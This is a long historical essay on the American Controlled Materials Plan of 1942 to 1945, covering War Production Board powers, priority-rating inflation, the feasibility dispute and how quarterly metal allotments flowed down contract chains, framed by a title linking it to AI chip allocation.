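# The Controlled Materials Plan of the Second World War and State Allocation of AI Chips

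## The war economy of 1942 and the forms of state control

The Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) was the system the United States used to divide steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers during the last years of the Second World War. The War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency that controlled American industrial production, announced the plan in November 1942 and put it into effect in the spring of 1943. The government decided how much metal a shipyard or a valve maker could have each quarter, but most manufacturers remained private firms whose owners ran the plants and took the profit. Congress wrote similar powers into the Defense Production Act of 1950, which makes the wartime system relevant to the current question of who should get the processors that train artificial intelligence.

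The shortage that led to the plan came largely from the government's own orders. In January 1942, a month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks, 20,000 anti-aircraft guns and 8 million tons of shipping within the year. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion in six months and another $60 billion in the next four. The Army, the Navy and the other buying agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the American economy had produced in any earlier year. About $20 billion of older orders were still outstanding. Many manufacturers accepted contracts that their plants had no room for, hoping to expand or find some other solution later.

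The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), issued by the WPB's predecessor, put American copper consumption in 1940 at 1,002,000 short tons and the expected supply for 1942 at 1,752,000, far more than the country had ever used in a year. But in November 1941, orders with a military or essential rating had taken 97.5 percent of the copper that officials had to distribute. At that rate they would take 1,708,000 tons in 1942, leaving 44,000 for everyone else. This projection somewhat overstates the civilian shortage, because the rated orders included goods such as health supplies and farm machinery. It also leaves out the larger program that followed the declaration of war.

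The programs soon competed for the same materials and factories. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the Navy, the Navy took aluminum from aircraft production, and pipelines took steel from the railroads. Some locomotive works switched to making tanks, and the officials buying the tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more.

### Why prices could not ration metal

In an ordinary market, a shortage of copper raises its price until some buyers give up. The government had prevented this by capping prices, and it capped metal prices earlier than those of most goods. Ceilings on iron and steel scrap took effect on April 3, 1941, under a schedule that the Office of Price Administration's *Iron and Steel Scrap* (1942) later revised. Time's *Freeze in Steel* reported that Leon Henderson, the new federal price controller, froze all steel prices that same spring, within days of taking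 office. Copper scrap also had price ceilings by February 1942, according to the Office for Emergency Management's weekly *Victory* (1942).

The general price freeze followed on April 28, 1942. It barred manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, with some exceptions, from charging more than the highest price each had charged in March 1942. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt write in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* that wholesale prices had risen by 125 percent in the period of the First World War, and officials wanted to avoid a repeat. They also quote the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then Henderson's deputy, who remembered the freeze as partly a way to gain time, because neither the Treasury nor Congress was planning taxes heavy enough to curb the rise in prices.

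Free prices could, to a large extent, have allocated materials for civilian goods, though they would have caused inflation. It seems doubtful that they could have done the same for war orders. The services had more money than industry could turn into weapons, so higher copper prices would have increased the Treasury's spending without settling whether a given ton should go into a destroyer or a bomber. A tight budget for each service might have forced that choice, but the appropriations of 1942 were too large to constrain them.

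The government still used prices to increase the supply of copper. It paid producers a premium of 17 cents a pound for output above a quota. In 1943 the premium covered about 21 percent of the supply and cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues cite an estimate that a higher price for all copper would have cost an additional $137.6 million. The premium could increase production, but the government still had to decide who got the copper, and the price controller no longer had that job. EBSCO's *Roosevelt Signs the Emergency Price Control Act* recounts that Roosevelt had put the control of prices and the control of production in separate agencies in August 1941.

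### The War Production Board and its legal powers

Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB) on January 16, 1942, and it lasted until November 3, 1945 (National Archives, *Records of the War Production Board*). Its chairman was Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, and the other members only advised him. Eight days after the founding order, *Executive Order 9040* (Roosevelt, 1942) abolished the Office of Production Management, transferred its powers to Nelson and made Nelson's decisions final.

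The law behind those decisions began with an act of June 28, 1940, on priority for defense orders, which Congress restated at length in the Second War Powers Act of March 27, 1942. Title III of that act (Statutes at Large, 1942) gave the president two distinct powers. The priority power let him put deliveries under a defense contract or subcontract ahead of all others, and compel a firm to accept such a contract and perform it first. The allocation power let him divide the supply of a material or of facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary, wherever defense needs would cause a shortage. Roosevelt delegated both powers to the WPB.

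Officials could inspect books and premises, and anyone who willfully broke a rule risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The act also protected firms that obeyed. A mill that broke a private contract to fill a Navy order owed its customer no damages, even if a court later struck down the rule the mill had followed.

### From prohibition to state ownership

The government used eight forms of control, often several on the same firm. They appear here in rough order of intrusiveness, meaning how many of the owner's decisions the state took over. This order does not reflect how much hardship each form caused. For example, a ban on its only product could close a small firm that a priority rating would have helped.

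**Prohibition** forbids a product or a use of a material and leaves other decisions to the firm. In the spring of 1942, the WPB banned all metals except iron and steel from pencils, one of several such rules listed in a later issue of the Office for Emergency Management's *Victory*. Many orders set a ceiling instead of a ban, so officials had to choose what to cap. Capping output was simple to administer and freed machinery and engineers for war work, while capping the metal in the product gave makers a reason to use less of it. The Office of Production Management therefore capped the steel in ice refrigerators, since makers could substitute wood, but capped the number of mechanical refrigerators.

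Under **priority** control, an order's rating obliges the supplier to fill it before lower-rated orders. The preference list of late 1941 put merchant ships in the top group, locomotives and freight cars in the next, and farm machinery below them. A foundry with orders for all three had to pour the ship castings first. The system did not limit the number of rated orders, and by mid-1942 they required more metal than was available.

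Under **allocation**, officials first estimate how much of a material will be available in a period, then decide how much each user gets. Each user's share, called an allotment, is a right to receive a stated quantity in that period, and the allotments must add up to the estimated total.

Truck tires show what allocation adds to priority ratings. Among orders with equal ratings, the earliest was filled first. The Army could predict its need for replacement tires from actuarial tables and order them far ahead, but manufacturers of new Army trucks learned of their contracts late, so their tire orders had to wait even though the Army needed both. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) describes the remedy, which became fully effective in the third quarter of 1944. Each claimant agency (a government body that stated its needs to the Board) received a fixed number of tires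 in each size group, and the total stayed within what the industry could make.

**Scheduling** determines what a factory makes, for whom and when. For scarce components such as engines and bearings, the WPB compared the makers' planned output with what all the claimants wanted, and it could move an order from an overloaded plant to a competitor with idle machines. In the fall of 1944 it stationed officers in seven engine plants, where manufacturers had to fill the most urgent spare-parts orders at once.

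**An overriding directive** is a command to deliver a specific article or quantity by a given time, regardless of other orders or controls. The WPB used directives in emergencies, such as when components were needed for escort vessels and landing craft.

Under **requisition**, the government took the property itself. Officials could do this only if the need was immediate and they had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms. Seizures were rare. In 1944 the War Production Board made seven and approved 46 by other agencies. These numbers probably understate the effect of requisition, because owners of kapok (a fiber) and crawler tractors sold voluntarily after negotiating with officials who could have seized the goods.

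**State ownership of a commodity** goes beyond single seizures. The government in effect became the owner of the crude rubber supply and issued rubber to manufacturers as they needed it.

**State ownership of factories** came mostly through new construction. The government paid for factories and tooling that private investors would not or could not finance, then handed them to companies to operate. The armed services ran some plants themselves, and these produced a considerable part of the guns and ammunition.

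### Control and ownership

Ownership consists of three rights: to use a thing, to profit from it, and to dispose of it, for example by selling it. Different forms of state control removed different combinations of these rights.

| Form of control | Use | Profit | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Lost for the banned purpose | Kept | Kept, except for banned sales |
| Priority | Kept, but rated work goes first | Kept | Firm cannot choose whom to serve first |
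| Allocation | Limited to the allotted quantity | Kept | Supplier delivers only as authorized |
| Scheduling | State sets the production timetable | Kept | State can reassign orders |
| Overriding directive | Lost for the named job | Kept | Lost for the named delivery |
| Requisition | Lost | Lost, with compensation | Lost, with compensation |
| State-owned commodity | Firm uses what the state issues | Kept on finished goods only | Lost for the raw commodity |
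| State-owned plant | Firm operates under contract, unless the state does | Operator earns a fee or contract profit | Belongs to the state |

"Kept" in the profit column means that the owner still received any profit. The government restricted that profit through price ceilings, an excess-profits tax, and a limit on fees for certain cost-plus contracts. The tax rates began at 25 to 50 percent in 1940 and rose repeatedly, and the Second War Powers Act capped the fees at 7 percent of estimated cost. All three could apply to a firm whether or not it used allocated metal.

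Under Title VI of the act, the owner of requisitioned goods received just compensation in the sense of the Fifth Amendment. Title III provided no such compensation for a firm that lost sales because an allocation order sent its copper elsewhere. Controlling materials was therefore much cheaper for the Treasury than buying them, and firms and their customers bore more of the cost.

State control of inputs, products, customers and prices left some owners with little real ownership while the war lasted. The controls on cork, for instance, covered both the division of the material and what the industries using it produced. But owners would still have their plants after the war, and they planned with that in mind. Losman and colleagues note that even after the United States entered the war, businessmen commonly feared a postwar glut and held back from adding capacity. They would not have worried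 about the postwar market if they had nothing left to gain or lose as owners. This worry also helps to explain why the government had to pay for so many plants.

### Who placed the contracts

The WPB had the authority to take over war buying as well, but Nelson declined to use it. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) had given special contracting powers to the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipbuilding, and Nelson left contracting with them. He told a Senate committee that a separate civilian buying organization could not have recruited the right men without exposing them to severe criticism. He also thought a transfer would slow production, which was already rising fast.

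There were good reasons to leave procurement with the services in January 1942, but doing so split the demand for metal from the responsibility for supplying it. The services decided what to buy, how much and from whom, without a comprehensive plan that added their programs together, while the WPB had to find the steel, copper and aluminum. In March the WPB also delegated the rating of military orders to the Army and Navy Munitions Board, a joint office of the two services, so the buyers now decided how urgent their own purchases were. Nelson asked the services to cut their programs but let them choose the cuts. The WPB's most direct control over the volume of war orders was its power over the metal that contractors needed.

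## Priority ratings and the Production Requirements Plan, 1940 to 1942

In the first half of 1942 the WPB used that power mainly through priority ratings, a system it had inherited and the armed services largely ran. The system began in the summer of 1940, when special military orders first received precedence, and the Office of Production Management widened it in March 1941. By the spring of 1942 it no longer worked. The WPB then tried to decide directly how much material each plant would get, under the Production Requirements Plan (PRP), but within a few months it decided to abandon the plan.

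### The rating scale

The first ratings had a letter and a number. They ran from A-1, the highest, down to A-10, followed by ten grades of B and ten of C. Military orders soon crowded A-1, so officials split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. When those filled up too, they added AA ratings and finally AAA ratings, according to *Defensive War*, a part of the Bureau of the Budget's history of the wartime government. Each addition pushed existing orders down the queue, so an A-1-a order that had been first in line now stood behind every AA order.

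By late 1941 B and C ratings were of little use. The Office of Production Management gave A ratings even to insecticides and farm machinery repairs, and any factory could claim an A-10 rating for spare parts and operating supplies. A manufacturer with a B rating could compete only for what remained after the A-rated orders, and very little copper remained.

Contractors could pass their priority ratings down to their suppliers. An Army or Navy officer looked up the finished article in a directive that ranked military goods and put the corresponding rating on the contract. If the contract was for a ship, the shipyard could apply the same rating to its order for a turbine, the turbine builder could apply it to a forging, and the forge could apply it to steel. In 1941 the manufacturer usually filled out the form to extend the rating and had an officer countersign it to certify that the quantities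 did not exceed what the contract required. By 1942, contractors with A ratings could extend them to whatever materials they themselves judged necessary.

A firm without a military contract had to apply to Washington for a priority rating. A maker of electrical equipment that needed brass, for example, sent in a form for that purchase. The Priorities Division recorded it and passed it to the power branch, which often checked with the copper and brass branch. A review section then compared the proposed rating with those for similar work, and the Director of Priorities signed the rating. Makers of more than 40 groups of products, from cranes to canning machinery, were exempt from this process because a blanket order covered their materials.

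In late 1941 officials handled several thousand of these individual applications a day. In June 1942 as many as 130,000 arrived in a week, for items such as valves, motors, wheelbarrows and paint brushes, not counting those sent to the Army and Navy Munitions Board.

### Priority inflation

Suppose a mill rolls 100 tons of steel plate a month. A shipyard orders 90 tons, and a week later a tank factory orders 60, both with the top rating. The rating puts them ahead of all other customers. The mill fills equally rated orders by date, so the shipyard gets all its plate and the tank factory gets 10 tons. Officials who need the tanks sooner can raise the factory's rating, but then the shipyard's sponsors can ask for a higher rating too.

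| What officials do | Shipyard (wants 90 tons) | Tank factory (wants 60 tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Give both orders the same rating | 90 | 10 |
| Raise the tank factory's rating | 40 | 60 |
| Raise the shipyard's rating to match | 90 | 10 |
| Allot the 100 tons instead | 55, for example | 45, for example |

If another 150 tons of top-rated orders arrive every month, the backlog grows by 50 tons a month. After six months it would keep the mill busy for three months. With an allotment, both buyers know in advance how much plate they will get and can plan accordingly, although the mill produces no more than before.

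As more orders received the highest ratings, each rating secured less metal, a process contemporaries called priority inflation. Most of the people who could have stopped it gained by adding to it. A procurement officer was responsible for delivering his own tanks or landing craft, and a higher rating improved his chances at no cost to his budget. If he settled for a modest rating while other officers did not, his contractors would go without metal. For a contractor, a high rating made it safer to sign more contracts. Because the rating had no expiry date and covered no fixed quantity, he could also use it to build up stocks. Mills had little reason to resist, since they could sell all their plate in any case.

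Railroads and other essential civilian industries that the war effort relied on could not wait indefinitely behind military orders, according to an account the U.S. Naval Institute published in January 1943. So they pressed for higher ratings, and officials created finer grades to tell the claims apart. The system never accounted for how many tons each grade would require.

Every quarter, the WPB's Requirements Committee divided the expected supply of each material among the main claimants. But the officials who issued ratings did not stay within those shares, and the shares would have been hard to enforce because they covered three months while ratings were valid at any time. *Defensive War* records that a rating or an allocation had become little more than a "hunting license."

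Some claimants insisted on getting their metal regardless of ratings, and officials gave them direct allocations. These were harmless while the quantities were small, but they eventually covered so many programs that little metal remained for ordinary rated orders. If officials had reserved 70 of the mill's 100 tons for direct allocations, the holders of top ratings would have been competing for the other 30.

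Metal also piled up in the wrong places. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) include a May 1942 report on shipbuilding by the economist Mordecai Ezekiel. He found that some steel companies had sent certain yards hundreds or thousands of tons of plate at least a month early, while falling far behind on total deliveries. Yards often lacked the sizes they needed next. The yards building the standard type of ship had received most of the steel, and the new yards building simpler emergency cargo ships had received too little.

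In September another member of the committee's staff, C. W. Chambers, reported that manufacturers' inventories had grown since 1939 by more than their sales justified. He blamed the reliance on ratings, the services' misuse of them, and the services' loans to contractors. His colleagues agreed that inventories were a problem but pointed out that it was hard to prove a particular stock excessive when a plant was about to increase its output. The worst cases were clear, however. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau's history, reports that WPB reviewers found steel in some shipyards that the builders could not use for 18 months, at a time when the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. It also reports that scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines shut down briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 because materials had stopped arriving.

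### The feasibility dispute

Better ratings could not have helped if the whole program was too large for the country to produce. The services had placed more than $100 billion of contracts in six months, including $68 billion for munitions, $12.6 billion for industrial expansion and $6.9 billion for military construction. Some of this work would run into later years, so the total alone does not show that any one year's program was too large. Settling that question, which officials called feasibility, required adding up the programs for each year and comparing them with what the country could produce.

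The task fell to the Planning Committee, three advisers whom Nelson had freed from operating duties. Its chairman, Robert Nathan, was a 33-year-old economist who had worked in the statistics division of the Office of Production Management, according to Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys*. Simon Kuznets, an economist known for measuring national income, headed its research.

The estimate presented at the committee's first meeting, on February 20, 1942, started from the output of the whole economy. National income in 1942 would be $105 billion to $110 billion, of which about $40 billion could go to munitions and war construction. For 1943 the figures were $125 billion and $60 billion. Pay and subsistence for the forces would probably cost another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943. The analysis also compared the program with supplies of labor and raw materials.

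In December 1941 the military program still fit under this ceiling. Munitions scheduled for 1942 totaled $27 billion, and equipping an army of 3.6 million men would take another $8 billion. Then the government enlarged its plans for merchant ships, naval vessels, new factories and Lend-Lease, the program of aid to allies. By February the schedules for 1942 had reached $47 billion. *Full Tide of War* gives a higher figure of about $60 billion, which the WPB calculated in January by adding up the services' programs. The two numbers may measure different things, since a service could want more than it had yet scheduled, but both exceeded $40 billion. Nelson decided at first that industry should try for the higher goal anyway.

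#### Why an impossible program did harm

The excess mattered because, Kuznets and Nathan argued, manufacturers made what they could instead of finishing the most urgent $40 billion of work and leaving the rest. Output ran well ahead of schedule on easy items and well behind on hard ones, and a usable weapon often needed both. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

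The excess orders also drew metal into new factories. Contractors with more orders than they could fill wanted new buildings and machines, whose makers also needed steel and machines. The Planning Committee warned in March 1942 that the country was building more plant than it could ever use, and repeated the warning in May and June. In April the WPB barred further expansion without its approval, but it automatically approved projects that the services requested.

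The president's high targets made it harder to fit military needs within the production thought possible. In the spring of 1942 the committee calculated that his goals for 1943, and the accompanying guns and ammunition, would cost $47 billion of the $60 billion it then thought possible, leaving $13 billion for naval vessels, artillery, soldiers' supplies, military construction and new plants. The committee advised Nelson to reduce the 1943 goal from 125,000 planes to between 105,000 and 110,000, and added that even this might have to be cut.

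Kuznets also objected that the services bought separately, which left nobody responsible for the program as a whole, and that officers planned strategy without regular advice on production. He and Nathan wanted a high-ranking body that would consider strategy and production together. Fred Searls, another member of the committee, used merchant ships to show why the two could not be separated. Some of the ships would carry the bauxite used to make aluminum for aircraft, even though a strategist might see them as competing with aircraft for metal.

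#### The military's reply

The first cuts came before the main confrontation. After the committee's report of March 17, Nelson went to the president and insisted that the services revise their programs. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion on February 1 to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May, before rising to $40 billion on September 1. On July 4 Roosevelt authorized Nelson to reduce the ship program because steel plate was short.

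In early September the committee sent Nelson a fuller analysis by Kuznets. Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who headed the Army's supply organization, was furious, according to HistoryNet. The Civilian Production Administration's minutes record his argument only as his opponents reported it. By their account, he admitted that industry would probably reach the 1942 goals about three months late, but objected that a revision would force the Army to recalculate its whole supply program. Other generals and admirals defended their own programs before the WPB and demanded deeper cuts in civilian goods.

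The services had some reason to doubt the economists. The WPB itself accepted that a high goal could encourage manufacturers, and the estimates had been too low. Industry produced about 10 percent more in 1942 than the $40 billion that the planners had considered the maximum, and by October 1942 the planners had raised their estimate for 1943 from $60 billion to $75 billion. But the 1942 total of about $44 billion was still far below the $60 billion in the original program.

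The physical figures led to the same conclusion without relying on an estimate of national income. Stacy May, the WPB's chief statistician, reported on October 8 that copper supplies fell 26 percent short of requirements and aluminum supplies 14 percent short. Searls added that shortages of particular shapes and parts were worse than an overall average showed.

#### The cutbacks

At a WPB meeting on October 6, Nathan argued that the program for 1943 was impossible. *Full Tide of War* puts that program at $115 billion. On October 19, Nelson sent a memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, comparing a capacity of roughly $75 billion with military requirements of about $92 billion, or $97 billion including work left over from 1942. Neither source explains the gap between $97 billion and $115 billion. The pay and subsistence that the committee had left out of its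 estimates might account for part of it.

Kuznets calculated that, within a total of $75 billion, protecting aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take about $49 billion. That would leave $26 billion for all other programs, which together had asked for $48 billion. The committee therefore told Nelson that the planned ground Army would have to shrink. Another reason was the shortage of shipping to carry and supply several million troops abroad. Somervell himself assumed that each soldier sent overseas would need at least 10 tons of cargo space.

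Kuznets also suggested that the services could keep their objectives but accept later delivery dates, which would relieve the factories just as much and might meet less resistance. Nelson took this approach in his memorandum, asking the Joint Chiefs to choose which parts of the program could wait until 1944 while protecting the president's goals for aircraft, merchant and escort vessels, and supplies to Russia.

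On November 26, the Joint Chiefs returned a revised program, reduced from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. The Army's supply program lost $6.9 billion, aircraft $3.7 billion and the Navy $3 billion, while miscellaneous items rose by $0.8 billion. The Army had meanwhile cut its supply program for 1942 to $31 billion, close to what manufacturers actually delivered.

The new total for 1943 was still about $5 billion above estimated capacity. Kuznets welcomed the reduction but noticed that the deepest cuts were to the ground Army, whose equipment was easier to produce. The revised program still required three times as many planes as in 1942, and the goal for merchant ships had increased.

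Kuznets and Nathan thus won most of the argument about size, but they had less success with the proposed body for strategy and production. May was already advising the committee by October to stop pressing for a new board and seek better cooperation among the existing ones. The dispute also affected the composition of the armed forces. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001), a study based on WPB documents, places a key decision about the forces' size directly after the dispute.

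### How the Production Requirements Plan worked

While this dispute went on, the WPB was trying to replace the ratings with a system based on quantities. The idea came from the makers of standard parts such as ball bearings, nuts and valves, who produced for stock before they knew who would buy and so could not wait for a customer's rating before ordering steel. Officials therefore let these firms report how much steel they had used and which ratings their customers held, and authorized them to buy stated amounts.

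A few manufacturers adopted a broader version voluntarily in December 1941. On June 2, 1942, the WPB made it compulsory for the metal-using industries from the third quarter, which began four weeks later. A committee studying the flow of materials had told Nelson that there was no time to introduce anything else by then. Each quarter the plan was supposed to run as follows:

1. Every plant filed a report in Washington. It listed the plant's products and their ratings, its orders, its stocks of critical materials and the quantities it would need in the coming months.
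2. Officials added up the requests for each material and compared the total with the expected supply.
3. The Requirements Committee divided each material among broad programs. The WPB planned to hold back a reserve for emergencies and mistakes.
4. Officials cut the individual requests to fit, and authorized each plant to buy a stated quantity of each material over three months.

Suppose a plant that makes electric motors asks for 40 tons of steel and 20 tons of copper, and reports 4 spare tons of copper. If there is only enough copper for 80 percent of the planned motors, the plant needs 32 tons of steel and 16 tons of copper. The WPB would let it buy 32 tons of steel but only 12 tons of copper, because it already has the other 4. Under separate controls, the steel branch might have approved the full 40 tons, leaving the plant with 8 tons of steel and no copper to use with it.

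The plan kept ratings but let a plant use them only on purchases up to its authorized quantity. Ratings would therefore again determine the order of deliveries within the quarter, as their designers had intended.

The Budget Bureau's history gives two figures for how many businesses the plan covered. *Defensive War* says the plan applied to about 30,000 plants from the third quarter of 1942, while *Full Tide of War* says it applied to about 10,000 of the larger war contractors from October. The Naval Institute's account supports the larger figure, describing about 30,000 reports a quarter that covered around 95 percent of the basic materials war industry required.

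The two figures may count different things, because a company could own several plants and each plant filed its own report. The dates may differ because the plan started slowly; Nathan acknowledged in August that it was not fully operating in the third quarter. No source confirms either explanation, but 30,000 seems the better estimate of how many reports officials had to process.

### Why the WPB abandoned it

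Critics of the PRP thought that no central office could run it. Officials could deal with an individual application by itself, but under the PRP they could not settle any plant's share until they had added up all the plants' requests. Each plant report was also longer and harder to check than an application, although there were only 30,000 reports a quarter, while applications would have come to about 1.7 million at the June rate of 130,000 a week. The Naval Institute's account calls the time needed to understand, analyze and process the plan perhaps its most serious limitation. The Planning Committee found that the stock figures were out of date by the time officials used them.

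A mistake could also do more damage under the PRP. A lost form might delay one purchase under the rating system, but opponents warned that under the PRP a firm whose report went missing would have to close, even if it made an essential part for a bombsight. They also objected that the plan divided metal according to manufacturers' existing orders, which would leave too little for new contracts or a change in the war program. Supporters replied that new contracts would carry their own allotments and that the reserve would cover errors.

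The more fundamental objection was that the WPB knew which plant wanted copper but often did not know what it was for. A bearing might end up in a patrol plane or a washing machine. The Army and Navy Munitions Board traced one order for raw material and found it was the sixty-fourth subcontract in a chain. Even knowing that some aluminum would go into a destroyer was not enough, since it might be for gun-aiming equipment or a decorative fitting. Some manufacturers did not know they were making ordnance parts. If most of a plant's visible business was unimportant, officials might cut off the metal for its essential work.

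The WPB tried to fix this with a code that identified the agency, program or general use behind each order. The code's categories were broad, and it took a long time to reach the bottom of the supply chain because every buyer had to pass it on to its suppliers. Officials therefore could not tell whether a subcontractor was producing the right number of parts or far too many. They might cut two plants equally when one had already made more than anyone needed.

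Defenders of the plan could answer that it was barely tried. They had predicted that the first few quarters would go badly before firms learned how to report. Julius Krug, who was in charge of priorities, was already improving the procedures for the fourth quarter when the Planning Committee began to discuss a replacement in late August. The reports had also revealed large excess inventories, and *Full Tide of War* credits the plan with helping production in many places.

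There is less evidence that the PRP failed for lack of staff. The WPB's field organization had 4,000 employees in August 1942, who helped businesses with their forms among other duties. But officials in Washington made nearly all decisions until early 1943, so the field staff did little to shorten the queue there.

The Army opposed the PRP from the start. *Defensive War* suggests its motives were mixed, because a successful PRP would have replaced the military rating system that the Army and Navy Munitions Board had built. *Full Tide of War* goes further and treats the later change of system as one way military leaders pursued control over the economy. Military opposition made it harder for the PRP to survive its early problems.

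But it was probably not the main reason the plan failed. The Planning Committee was then fighting the Army over the size of the war program and had no wish to strengthen it, yet the committee reached a similar conclusion about the PRP. Charles Hitch, a member of its staff, compared the options and reported on September 3 that the WPB should distribute metal through the makers of finished products. Those firms knew what they were building and when they needed each part. To get the same result with the PRP, the WPB would have had to add separate controls over programs, schedules and conservation, and Hitch expected serious difficulties with all of them.

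The committee recommended that the WPB introduce such a system for important programs by January 1, 1943, and keep the PRP for special purposes. Thomas Blaisdell, its third member, agreed but worried that the services would overdraw their allotments or describe their needs so broadly that the WPB could not check how they used the metal. Nathan thought suitable rules could prevent both. On November 2 the WPB announced the CMP, under which allotments would follow the chain of contracts. The PRP stayed in use until the CMP replaced it in 1943.

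## How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, who put the CMP together, was an investment banker and a former chairman of the Army and Navy Munitions Board. Nelson made him a vice chairman of the WPB in the third week of September 1942, and he immediately began looking for a replacement for the PRP. Several groups already had proposals. A WPB committee on steel had just returned from England, and on September 22 it recommended the British system, in which a central authority divided the steel among government departments and each department authorized its own contractors' purchases. A group of automotive engineers had devised a "warrant plan" that would give each prime contractor warrants for the critical materials and parts its war contracts required. The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of every critical material and the freedom to distribute it as they chose.

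According to *Full Tide of War*, Eberstadt shut these groups in a room with British advisers who had flown in to help, and they settled on a compromise. The services got bulk quantities to divide, much as British departments did, and the metal would reach subcontractors through the prime contractors, as the engineers had proposed. The WPB would set each agency's quantity every quarter, after the agency had shown what it planned to build, instead of giving the services fixed percentages. A fixed percentage would have given the Army the same share of the steel whether or not it had a good use for it.

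Nelson announced the plan on November 2, 1942. It took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1. It ran for ten quarters, until the end of the war. To prepare in the months before April, the WPB opened schools in Washington and around the country to train its own staff, Army and Navy officers, and businessmen. The War Production Board's *Materials. Controlled materials plan, CMP regulations nos. 1 and 2* (1943) gave firms the first formal rules in January. Its *Controlled materials plan. consumer allotment accounting manual* (1943), a 22-page guide to the bookkeeping, followed in February.

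### One quarter, from estimate to delivery

Metal for the second quarter of 1943 required paperwork that began in the previous November. *Victory*, by then the weekly bulletin of the Office of War Information, published the planned timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November and December 1942 | Claimant agencies collect bills of materials from their contractors |
| January 1, 1943 | Claimants submit their requirements to the WPB |
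| January 15 | The WPB's steel, copper and aluminum branches finish a first comparison of requirements with supply |
| February 1 | The Requirements Committee gives each claimant its allotment |
| February and early March | Claimants divide their allotments among prime consumers, who divide them among secondary consumers |
| March 15 | Firms have placed their orders for April with the mills |
| April 1 | The quarter begins |

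The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (November 14, 1942) defined a bill of materials as a list of how much of each material physically went into a product, including what became scrap. If a machinist cut an 80-pound shaft from a 100-pound bar, the bill had to show the 100 pounds, plus a reasonable allowance for rejected parts and testing. It left out supplies that a factory used up without building them into anything, such as lubricants and grinding wheels.

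A prime consumer was a firm that received its allotment from a claimant agency, and a secondary consumer received its allotment from a prime consumer or another secondary consumer. The prime consumer had to produce a complete bill for the finished article, so it added its subcontractors' figures to its own. It did not count equipment that the government would buy elsewhere and deliver to it, because the maker of that equipment reported the metal on a separate bill. It also had to send a revised bill whenever a design change substantially altered its monthly need for any material.

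Claimants could also ask for each material's lead time, the number of months between the metal leaving the mill and the agency accepting the finished product. Plate for a ship's hull might have a lead time of six months. Bar steel for a forged part of the same ship might need nine, because workers had to forge, heat-treat, machine and fit it before the ship could pass its tests. The Navy could then work out from a list of ships due in December that it needed the plate in June and the bar in March, information that priority ratings had not included.

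Each claimant multiplied the bills by the number of tanks, ships or railroad cars it planned and sent the totals to the WPB. It stated separately what it wanted for production, for construction, and for maintenance, repair and operating supplies. Its estimates had to cover the coming quarter and the rest of the period up to mid-1944, so that officials could see demand about 18 months ahead.

The metal branches then compared these requests with the expected supply. They divided each metal into categories because mills might be unable to roll enough plate even when there was enough steel in total. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts 13 categories of carbon steel, 10 of alloy steel, 21 of aluminum and several of copper.

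The Requirements Committee made the division. Every claimant and the State Department had a representative on it, but the representatives did not vote on the outcome. The WPB defined a decision of the committee as a decision of its chairman, Eberstadt. Nelson told reporters that when the services competed for the same metal, the committee would follow the instructions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that any service could appeal to the Board or to him.

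Gropman names a different body as the plan's administrator, the Production Executive Committee under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. He is probably describing a later arrangement, because that committee became the main power inside the WPB after February 1943, when Nelson dismissed Eberstadt.

Decisions about how much metal to pass on were called allotments at every level. The Requirements Committee made an allotment when it set the amount a claimant could receive in a period. A claimant, prime consumer or secondary consumer made one when it set how much of its share would go to the next firm down. Each allotment to a firm was supposed to match an authorized schedule, which was an approved number of articles to make or use in a stated period. The plan therefore tied the metal to the order for the product, which the PRP had not done.

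Firms received their allotments as allotment numbers. A number on a purchase order entitled the buyer to delivery from a mill, and priority ratings no longer decided who got controlled materials. Ratings still applied to everything else, including rubber, chemicals and finished parts. Among orders with the same rating, those with an allotment number were filled first. An AA-3 order with a number therefore came before one without, but after an AA-2X order.

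The WPB also had to ensure that mills produced the shapes customers had a right to buy. It planned to send most producers a monthly production directive specifying how much of each form to make or ship. A mill that received orders beyond its stated capacity had to refuse them and tell the metal branch. A customer who had a valid allotment number but couldn't find a mill to take the order could ask the same branch for help. The right to delivery therefore did not guarantee a particular mill or date, and its value depended on how well the branches had estimated the supply.

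The branches then tracked orders placed with the mills and the mills' shipments. Firms with more than a specified stock of controlled materials had to report it within 15 days of the end of each quarter. A bill of materials showed what a product required but not what the manufacturer already had, so without these reports a firm with a large stockpile could have received a full allotment every quarter and left the stockpile untouched. The PRP, by contrast, had subtracted a plant's stocks from its request.

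Anyone who willfully broke the rules risked the fine and prison term set by the Second War Powers Act. According to the War Production Board, accused firms could put their case to a compliance commissioner, and a firm could appeal for exemption from an order that caused it unjustified hardship. The Board had an interest in describing its procedures as fair, and in its report for 1944 it cited them as evidence that it had run the war economy democratically.

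### Class A and Class B products

Passing allotments of metal down the chain of contracts works well for a ship's rudder, because the rudder maker knows which ship it is for and the shipyard knows how much steel it takes. It works badly for electric motors. A motor manufacturer might sell to several hundred customers, including shipyards, tank factories, bakeries and railroads, and each would have to pass along an allotment of a few hundred pounds of steel and copper. These allotments would come from different claimants at different times, and the manufacturer would have to keep them separate even though it made all the motors on the same production line. It might also build standard models for stock before it had any customer to ask for an allotment.

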